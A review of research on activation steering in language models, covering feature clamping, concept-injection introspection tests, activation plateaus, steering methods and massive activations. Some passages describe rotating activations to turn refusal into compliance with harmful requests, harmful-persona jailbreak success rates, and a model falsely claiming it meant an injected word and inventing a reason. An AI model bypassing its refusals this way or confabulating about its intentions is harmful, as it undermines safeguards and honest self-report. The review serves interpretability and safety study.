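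The model still answers the question in proper sentences when it makes the false claim about its identity, so it has not yet lost coherence. It may make the claim because the clamp acts on every token, including those that refer to the model. The feature's meaning is also uncertain at this strength. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, and no text in the data activates this one at ten times its maximum.

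Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a feature beyond its observed range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature, whereas ordinary text activates several related features together. If so, clamping a feature at 5 times its maximum may push the residual stream as a whole much less far outside its usual range than it pushes the feature. At 100 times the maximum, the added vector probably dominates the stream, and one would expect endless repetition once the output stops depending on the prompt.

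They also compared clamping to steering vectors built from one or two example texts, using seven concepts on which clamping had worked. They adjusted the strength of each vector by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the model produced nonsense. For two concepts, the vectors worked about as well as clamping. For the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, they found no useful strength. The test was informal, and vectors built from more examples might have done better.

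### The range in which test scores held

These demonstrations rest on a few chosen examples. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) measured how steering affects Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. At some extreme settings the model became unusable.

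Durmus and colleagues were surprised that the range was the same for every feature. But they tested only nine strengths and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so the true limits could differ somewhat between features without showing up in the results. If their strengths are in the same units as the multiples in the table, the Golden Gate and scam email examples lie well outside the range. The most striking demonstrations may therefore have come from a model whose general knowledge was already impaired, although the Golden Gate feature was not among the 29 features tested.

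A feature could affect subjects other than its own even when test scores stayed stable. When the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias rose from −5 to 5, the model's score for gender bias increased by 10%, but its score for age bias increased by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with a change of 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Side effects like these can appear well below the strength at which a capability test shows that the model has stopped functioning.

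Durmus and colleagues suspected that adding a constant to features can create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. They suggested instead multiplying features that are already active, which would leave a feature at zero wherever the text is unrelated to it. Similar trouble occurs in Llama models. *Mind the coherence gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, evaluated a commercial tool for steering them with features and found that keeping the text coherent was a significant problem.

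### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used steering to study whether a model can report on its own internal state. Conversation alone can't settle this, because a model trained on human writing can produce plausible claims about its thoughts whether or not they are true. Lindsey therefore injected a known concept into the model's activations and compared the model's report with that concept.

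To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream at the end of a prompt asking the model to talk about bread, then subtracted the average over 100 other words. In the experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at one layer, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8, from just before this question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. Another Claude model graded the answers.

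These strengths are not comparable with the multiples used for clamping. They apparently multiply the concept vector at its original length, so a strength of 2 adds a vector twice as long as the difference between the activation for "bread" and the average activation.

Lindsey tested how well nine Claude models detect injected concepts, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Even at that layer and those strengths, only about 20% of trials succeeded. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

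With 50 trials per setting, a success rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%, and no false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The difference between the success rate and the false positive rate is real, but the 20% may be too high because Lindsey picked the best layer and strength after seeing the results. A later test of Opus 4.1 with a slightly different prompt gave 18%, so this selection probably inflated the success rate only a little.

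When the injection was too weak, the model usually said it detected nothing. It failed to report some concepts even at strengths that were sufficient for others. Sometimes the concept affected the model's wording even though the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's answer. With "dust" injected, the model described a speck of dust as though it were there, and with "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Lindsey calls this "brain damage". At still higher strengths the text was often garbled. As with feature clamping, the useful strengths are between those too weak to have an effect and those that make the text incoherent, but with concept injection most trials fail even at the best setting.

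### Controls for the "yes"

Naming the right concept is weak evidence of introspection, because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread whatever it is asked. Lindsey accepts this and relies mainly on the model first answering "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the idea of injection, so answering "yes" seems to require some further processing.

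Lindsey tested a simpler explanation, that injecting concepts makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. On 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, injection did not make the model say yes more often. At high strengths its answers were incoherent, and so neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at strength 2.

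The model might also say yes because that answer lets it talk about the concept. The slightly different prompt mentioned above tested this by inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could also talk about the injected concept after saying no. The success rate was almost unchanged.

The result depends heavily on the prompt's explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

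A separate experiment shows that a report can depend on the model's internal state and still be false. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the earlier part of the conversation, the model more often falsely claimed that it had intended the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer evidently draws on its earlier activations.

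### Replications and rival explanations

Several groups have repeated the basic experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used a Qwen model and a Llama model. Its first two experiments included 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, far more than Lindsey's 50 per setting. Both models sometimes reported an injection, and Qwen did so at lower strengths than Llama.

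They disagree with Lindsey about what these reports contain. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), they argue that the models detect that something is abnormal but can't reliably identify the concept, and often fall back on common words. Similarly, in Lindsey's own data, Opus 4.1 also reported injections when the added vector was the negative of a concept vector, which has no obvious meaning. The words it then named followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspected that the model had made them up. The clearest disagreement is therefore over how often a correct name reflects access to the concept, since steering alone could have produced it.

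Lederman and Mahowald also investigated an explanation of detection called probability matching. A model steered towards bread assigns a higher probability to text about bread and a lower one to everything else. The prompt, which is about neural networks and injected thoughts, then becomes improbable, and the model might answer yes because the prompt seems out of place. On this account, the model would be inferring its answer from the input, without any access to its internal state. Lindsey's unrelated questions don't rule this out, because a prompt that seems out of place gives the model no reason to say that humans can breathe underwater.

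*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect injections accurately, but questions whether they do so by representing their own states. They may instead be sensitive to irregularity of any kind and report it, much as a reader can find a sentence odd without thinking about their own mind. Lindsey lists a representation of the model's own state among the requirements for introspection, but acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate one.

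*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across a variety of prompts. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. The paper also traces detection to many directions in the model's feed-forward layers. This counts against the simplest sceptical explanation, that concept vectors happen to contain a component that produces a "yes". It is weaker evidence against the irregularity explanation, since a general anomaly detector could also use many directions.

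Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injected concepts comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey also found that models without post-training often reported injections that hadn't happened and did no better than chance overall. He told the news site Transformer that the ability "emerged without training", which is true only in the sense that nobody had trained the models on this task. Post-training also seems to limit the ability. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so the 20% detection rate in the original experiment may partly reflect a tendency to answer no.

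Training on the task makes a much larger difference. Macar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect steering. It detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of concepts not used in training, with no false positives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that fine-tuning may create a mechanism specific to this task, so the result doesn't show what a model could do before fine-tuning.

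### Reports under a strong injection

As the injection grows stronger, the model mentions the concept more often and its answers become less coherent. Both trends weaken self-reports as evidence. Naming the concept correctly is weaker evidence the more strongly the vector pushes the model towards that word. So is answering "yes" if the model can no longer answer other questions properly.

The absence of false positives doesn't solve this, because Lindsey measured it in trials without an injection. It shows how often an undisturbed model says yes, but not how often a badly disturbed one would say yes for some other reason. The unrelated questions do test a disturbed model, and at strength 2 the answers support Lindsey's interpretation. At high strengths the answers are incoherent, so this control fails where it is needed most. Comparisons with meaningless vectors of the same length can also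 help.

The treatment of incoherent answers can determine whether detection appears to rise or fall as injections get stronger. Lindsey counts these answers as failures, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude them because they consider them uninformative about introspection. In a hypothetical test with 100 trials at each strength, 90 answers are coherent at a moderate strength and 27 of those report an injection, while at a high strength only 30 are coherent and 15 of those report one. Detection falls from 27% to 15% by Lindsey's count and rises from 30% to 50% by Lederman and Mahowald's. Both counts are valid, but the second covers only the trials in which the model stayed coherent, and the vector may have had the least effect in those trials. A fall in Lindsey's count is also ambiguous, because a model may still register a disturbance after it has lost the ability to report it.

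The best evidence comes from moderate injection strengths, such as strength 2 for Opus 4.1, where the model can still answer ordinary questions and the concept doesn't yet dominate its output. Opus 4.1's reports at that strength are good evidence that the injection affects its answers in some way beyond making it more likely to say yes. They don't show whether the model is representing its own state or reacting to a prompt that no longer fits.

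Another way to reduce the problem is to stop the injection before the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald did this in one experiment, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) did so throughout, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reads part of the conversation with the vector added, then writes its whole answer without it. *Latent Introspection* concludes that models can detect such earlier injections. Because the vector no longer directly affects each word of the answer, a yes is harder to dismiss as damaged output. However, the model can still draw on the altered activations of earlier tokens through attention, and a mismatch between those activations and the text could lead it to say yes.

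## Tests that separate the size of a perturbation from its direction

A vector added to the residual stream can break a language model because it is too long, or because it points somewhere the model's activations never go in normal text. Raising the steering strength doesn't separate the two explanations, because a stronger vector both lengthens the stream and turns it. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream and m times as long, it turns the stream by arctan(m) and multiplies the stream's length by √(1 + m²).

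| m | Turn | Length of the stream (originally 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 |
| 0.31 | 17° | 1.05 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 56° | 1.80 |
| 10 | 84° | 10.05 |

Because of normalisation, the next layer responds only to the turn, while the extra length makes the outputs of later blocks count for less.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Gemma collapsed early, at m = 0.31. If the added vector was at right angles to the stream, this arithmetic shows that the stream turned by 17° and grew by 5%. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the stream's length at the last token of many prompts in four models, and its standard deviation was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. Growth of 5% is therefore ordinary, and the length of the stream probably didn't cause the collapse.

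### Plateaus in the residual stream

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied how models respond to changes of ordinary size. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, for two prompts. Calling these activations A and B, they ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

A + α(B − A)

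for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At each value they measured how far the stream after the last layer had moved from its original position. They used two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" replacing "very". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output barely changed at first, then changed steeply, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and infer that prompts with different meanings usually lie in different regions.

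Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books. The median curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so models learn these plateaus. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The steep part of the curve occurs because the activation crosses from one meaning to another, not because the model breaks down. In the example pairs, which differ only in one word, the model ends up predicting what would follow the second prompt. No activation along the way is longer than both A and B, so a steep response can occur without any large values.

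The curves also have no sharp threshold, though they do have a steep section. Every operation in these networks is continuous, so a small enough change in α always produces a small change in the output. The median curve may look less steep than the individual curves if the steep section comes at different values of α for different prompts.

How flat the plateau looks depends on the measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses the distance between activations because plots of KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change, tend to obscure plateaus. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) uses KL divergence, and its curves typically start with a plateau and then rise roughly linearly. It moves activations by up to 101 units, while two real activations are 82 units apart on average. These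 sweeps therefore show how the output starts to change at the end of a plateau, but they don't reach the very large strengths at which the output stops depending on the prompt.

### Choosing a random direction

If only size mattered, a random vector would do as much damage as a meaningful one of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on about two million tokens in GPT-2 small and found that the result depends on how the random vector is chosen.

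Vectors drawn uniformly from all directions had the least effect. Differences between two real activations from unrelated texts had a larger effect, as did differences between two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. A uniformly random vector is probably a weak test because it spreads its length evenly over hundreds of dimensions, while real activations vary mostly along fewer of them.

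Moving the current activation towards another activation had a larger effect still, because this also removes the original. Suppose the two activations have length 1 and are at right angles. Moving √2 units towards the second replaces the first completely and turns the activation by 90°, while moving the same distance at right angles to the first leaves it in place and turns the activation by only 55°. Heimersheim and Mendel moved activations towards random targets in an earlier study of GPT-2, and Lee and Heimersheim consider this an unfair baseline for directions that leave the original in place.

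The choice of baseline can change whether features seem special. Every set of sparse autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random vectors. Some sets had more effect than the covariance-matched vectors, and others had less.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, also held the activation's length constant. They turned an activation a by an angle α towards a direction d:

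a(α) = a cos α + ‖a‖ u sin α

where u is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. For any given angle, every direction moves the activation equally far, so differences in the response come from direction alone.

They made most of these turns at layer 2 and measured the response near the end of the model, taking the median over 30 short prompts. Some directions came from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the gender and wealth directions had more effect than random ones on at least 63% of the prompts at every angle. Direction therefore matters when size is fixed, although random turns had as much effect on a large minority of prompts.

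Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then looked for the "plateau-breaking angle", at which the response passes a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions in a pair can produce, so the angle exists even if the curve is smooth. For mixtures of two directions, they fitted

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles of the two pure directions, and φ sets the mixture, with 45° giving equal parts. If p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same angle as either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture breaks it at a larger angle.

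The exponent p averaged 2.42 for directions from matched sentences and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the three control types, which included differences between randomly paired activations. The gap is clear, but its practical effect is small, since at p = 2.42 the sine of the breaking angle is only about 6% larger for an even mixture than for a pure direction. The exponent stayed above 2 in six models from different families, and when the researchers added vectors without restoring the original length. For changes of this size, the extra length seems to make little difference.

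A model can respond strongly to a perturbation and still write readable text. In a published example, Gemma-2-9B wrote readable sentences about poverty after a 30° turn, well beyond the 17° at which a Gemma model's text apparently collapsed in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that no single angle marks the point of collapse.

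### Breakdown at constant length

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, tested whether a model can break down when the length of its activations never changes. They rotated activations within a plane:

h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Here h_P is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. b₁ separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and b₂ captures how that direction varies between layers. The operation sets the angle of h_P to θ and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

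Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation after every normalisation layer in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, increasing θ in steps of 10°. As θ went through a full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing.

The models with 7 billion parameters or more produced coherent text at every rotation angle. Two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. For Qwen2.5-3B, the perplexity of the text was well above its unsteered level over more than half the circle. Since the rotation doesn't lengthen activations, this is good evidence that changing their direction alone can break a model.

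An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, kept perplexity lower and closer to normal. On six shortened benchmarks of 100 questions each, accuracy mostly stayed stable across rotation angles, except that Qwen2.5-3B did worse between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suspect that other features overlap with the steering plane in small models. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, which supports their choice of plane for controlling refusal but doesn't show whether random rotations damage coherence.

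Rotation keeps an activation's length constant, but it also limits how far the activation can move, so the larger models' stability can't be credited to constant length alone. If the activation's component in the plane of rotation is a tenth as long as the whole activation, even a half-turn moves the activation by only a fifth of its length and changes its direction by about 11°. Adding a short vector might have been just as harmless. A fair test would compare rotation with adding a vector that turns the activation by the same angle.

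### Adding only what is missing

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already have the desired property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two methods that first measure ρ, the activation's component along the unit steering vector v̂.

| Method | Operation | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | h′ = h + αv | every token |
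| Target projection | h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ | tokens with ρ < m |
| Mirror projection | h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ | tokens with ρ < m |

The vector v has the same direction as v̂. The boundary m comes from a classifier trained to separate, for example, honest from dishonest responses. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ among the honest responses. If m = 0 and s = 4, target projection raises ρ by 5 for a token at −1 and by 7 for a token at −3, and leaves a token at 1 unchanged.

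The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a system prompt telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 94 | 95 | 83 | 95 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 31 | 94 | 20 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, fixed addition | 80 | 93 | 71 | 95 |
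| Bad prompt, target projection | 66 | 92 | 77 | 95 |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 54 | 93 | 78 | 95 |

These are the best settings for each method, and coherence hardly differs between them. At higher strengths, fixed addition made the text incoherent, but the other two methods did not within the ranges tested. At their best settings, the projection methods also kept MMLU accuracy within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model. Fixed addition lowered accuracy when steering towards compassion, and accuracy collapsed at higher strengths.

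All three methods push along the same direction, so direction can't explain why only fixed addition caused a collapse. The methods differ in which tokens they move and how far. The length of the change grew with strength under fixed addition but stayed fairly flat under the other two. This is some of the better evidence that size matters, at least along these directions.

Which tokens the method corrects also matters. On Llama-3.3-70B, target projection towards honesty lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%. The paper attributes this drop to neutral tokens that fell below the boundary, which the method corrected even though nothing was wrong with them.

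A coherence score can also miss damage. Steering Llama away from toxicity with fixed addition at α = 3 left coherence at 90.5. With steering at the same strength three layers later, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. With the projection methods, that rate stayed between 44% and 53%.

Target projection doesn't necessarily keep activations in their normal range. The best target for honesty on Qwen3.6-27B was 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. That figure exaggerates the shift, because the standard deviation was calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. Still, the responses scored 92 for coherence, so moving activations outside the reference range along one direction doesn't always break a model.

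### Gates and limits

An activation of normal length can still be out-of-distribution, and a check on length alone would miss it. For example, in a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a random vector of the usual length is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, with a typical cosine of about 0.016.

Dalili and colleagues therefore restore the original length after steering and also check whether the prompt is familiar. They compare its activation x with examples of desired and undesired behaviour and calculate

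u(x) = −log(φ(x)ψ(x))

where φ and ψ are weighted sums that are large when x is close to the undesired and desired examples respectively. They then find r(x), the fraction of a set of reference prompts with a lower u. If r(x) = 0.99, the prompt is less familiar than 99% of the reference prompts. A gate weakens steering or switches it off when the examples give too little support for it.

A second factor,

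s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos(x, μ)))

weakens steering on activations that already point in the desired direction μ, where κ controls how quickly it does so. Dalili and colleagues report that their method largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks, while several earlier methods improved truthfulness at a substantial cost in mathematics and general knowledge.

The gate examines the prompt before steering, so it can't detect when steering produces an unusual activation. It instead addresses the damage caused by applying a vector to text unlike the examples that produced it. Because the full method also restores length and adapts the direction, its overall results don't show how much each part contributes.

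*The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits steering more directly, with a method called activation capping. The axis is a direction v that separates a model's default assistant persona from other roles it can play. Capping applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v. If this component is below τ, the operation raises it to τ, and otherwise nothing changes.

The name is misleading because the operation sets a lower limit on the activation's component along v and doesn't limit the activation's length. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, it changes (−1, 5) to (2, 5), which is slightly longer, and leaves (100, 5) unchanged. It therefore wouldn't protect a model from an enormous activation in the assistant direction. Replacing min with max would set an upper limit instead, but still only along v.

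The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 responses, close to the average for the default assistant. They capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Without capping, prompts that assigned the models a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models tested. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same evaluations, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

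When steered without a limit along the same axis, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose once they were pushed far enough away from the assistant, and output quality fell at high strengths. The contrast fits the idea that moving activations too far along a direction does the damage, while moving them back to an ordinary value is safe. The evidence would be stronger if it included a test of a floor on a random direction that changed activations by the same amount.

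Which activations count as ordinary also depends on the reference data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's default activations lie below the English floor, capping will alter normal text. If they lie well above it, capping may do nothing when the persona drifts.

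### Controls for a claim about magnitude

An experimenter who claims that a model broke down because a vector was too large needs at least five controls.

| Control | What to do | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | Raise the strength from zero until the output stops changing, relative to the usual activation length | A gradual decline from a steep change |
| Random directions | Add several vectors of equal length, including differences between real activations | The vector's length from its direction |
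| Fixed-length rotation | Turn the activation by the same angle without lengthening it | The turn from the extra length |
| Dependence on the prompt | Compare next-token probabilities for different prompts at each strength | A fixed output from a damaged one that still responds |
| Several prompts | Repeat the sweep and report the spread | A general effect from one prompt's peculiarities |

If random vectors break the text at about the same length as the chosen vector does, the chosen vector's direction isn't needed to explain the breakdown. But adding a random vector also turns the activation, so the turn could still be responsible. If rotating the activation by the same angle, without changing its length, leaves the text intact, the extra length is the more likely cause.

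Adding a vector and rotating the activation differ most near 90°. A 90° rotation replaces the original activation as completely as adding an infinitely long vector at right angles would. The later blocks can still change the rotated activation by their usual amount, but they have little effect after a very long vector is added. If the model recovers from the rotation but not from the addition, it probably fails to recover because the later blocks' outputs are too small relative to the added vector.

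A simple way to measure how much the output depends on the prompt is to take half the sum of the absolute differences between two prompts' next-token probabilities. This value is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. For the two prompts in the earlier steering example, it falls from 0.70 without steering to 0.11 at α = 10 and approaches zero at very large strengths. If the text were incoherent while the value stayed well above zero, the prompt would still be affecting the output, and the incoherence would have another cause.

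Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments come closest to this standard among those here. They combined sweeps, several kinds of random direction, fixed-length rotation and 30 prompts. They measured how far activations moved, but not whether the text broke down or whether the outputs for different prompts converged.

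## Very large activations that language models produce and rely on

Many language models produce very large activations in a few entries of the residual stream whenever they process ordinary text, without a researcher adding a large vector as in the steering experiments. These activations are thousands of times larger than the typical one, yet the models write normally with them and stop working properly if a researcher sets them to zero.

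### Where the values appear

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state, which is the residual stream of all tokens after a given layer. The table lists the four largest magnitudes they found in one hidden state from each of three models.

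| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

Some activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. Such massive activations are very rare. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a hidden state are massive.

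Massive activations occur at predictable positions. In LLaMA2-7B, they are always in channels 1415 and 2533, where a channel is one entry of the residual stream. They occur at the first token of the text, whatever it is, and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, while Mixtral also has them at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

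The values appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they arise in the second of 32 layers and stay almost constant until layer 30. They also change little from one text to another. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The largest in LLaMA2-13B had a mean of −1,278 and a standard deviation of 15.

### Replacing the values with zero or with their mean

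An activation that hardly depends on the text can't carry much information about it. To test whether the model relies on these activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the computation as usual.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
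| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two possible answers per question and two have four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Setting a handful of very large activations to zero therefore removed all measured ability. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect.

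Replacing the massive activations with their means did not harm the model's performance, which shows that the model uses them as constants. They work like the biases in an ordinary layer, except that the model stores them in the activations of a few tokens rather than in its weights. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Full stops and line breaks suit it because they carry little meaning that would be lost.

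The two replacements also show why zero is a poor neutral value. In LLaMA2-7B, zero is 18 standard deviations below the mean of the largest activation, and in LLaMA2-13B it is nearly 90 standard deviations away. A value in the thousands is normal for these entries, and zero is out-of-distribution. The collapse shows that the later layers depend on the values they received during training, but it doesn't show that a language model has to work this way.

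### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the largest activation in Llama-7B to a single weight, which they call a super weight. It is at row 3968, column 7003 of the last feed-forward matrix in the model's third layer. This weight multiplies an intermediate activation that is already unusually large, and the product dominates the feed-forward output in channel 3968.

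Setting this one weight to zero lowered Llama-7B's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.67 to 1,211. When Yu and colleagues instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose to 6.08. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, because its effect also depends on the size of the activation it multiplies.

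Without the super weight, the model shifts probability to very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns 81.4% probability to "cold", while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

Removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. To test whether the shrinkage alone explains the damage, Yu and colleagues restored the activation while leaving the weight at zero. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, which they count as recovering 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because on two of the seven tests the published scores after this repair match those of the undamaged model to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the repair recovered 31% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity also stayed high, at 721. The super weight must therefore have other important effects,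 perhaps because it acts on every token, not just the one with the massive activation.

They also multiplied the weight by factors from 0 to 3. In each model shown, some increase in this already extreme value improved accuracy very slightly, whereas removing it was disastrous.

Yu and colleagues found the super weight of Llama 2 7B in row 2533 and that of Llama 2 13B in row 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found massive activations in both of these channels. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and the most in any model was six.

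It is still unclear how widely language models depend on single weights in this way. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two fully open models. It also found that removing weights chosen only for their size had no effect, and concluded that looking for large weights won't find super weights in every modern model. The other models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations.

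Models also differ in how much they depend on a single channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One of its channels has very large values at every token, up to five times as large as the next outlier. Removing that channel made the model repeat itself in loops, whatever the prompt. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems. The paper attributes this to the lack of a single dominant channel in Llama. Other channels with large values may have been enough to keep it working.

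Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in these models, where a very small number of experts are crucial.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a massive activation can come from the direction of the input vector to the feed-forward block. The vector's length can't be the cause, because RMSNorm removes differences in length.

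Most current language models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU:

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the normalised input, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative.

If SiLU(x) is approximately x, the block multiplies two quantities that are both linear in h, so its output is quadratic. In channel k it is

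F_k(h) ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i · h)(u_i · h) = hᵀS_k h

where g_i and u_i are the rows of W_gate and W_up, w_ki is an entry of W_down, and S_k is a symmetric matrix built from all of these. In the channels with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one eigenvalue λ of S_k was far larger than the rest. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

F_k(h) ≈ λ(s · h)²

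RMSNorm makes ‖h‖² equal to d, the number of channels (the learned gains can be absorbed into the matrices that follow). If θ is the angle between h and s, then s · h = √d cos θ, and so

F_k(h) ≈ λd cos²θ

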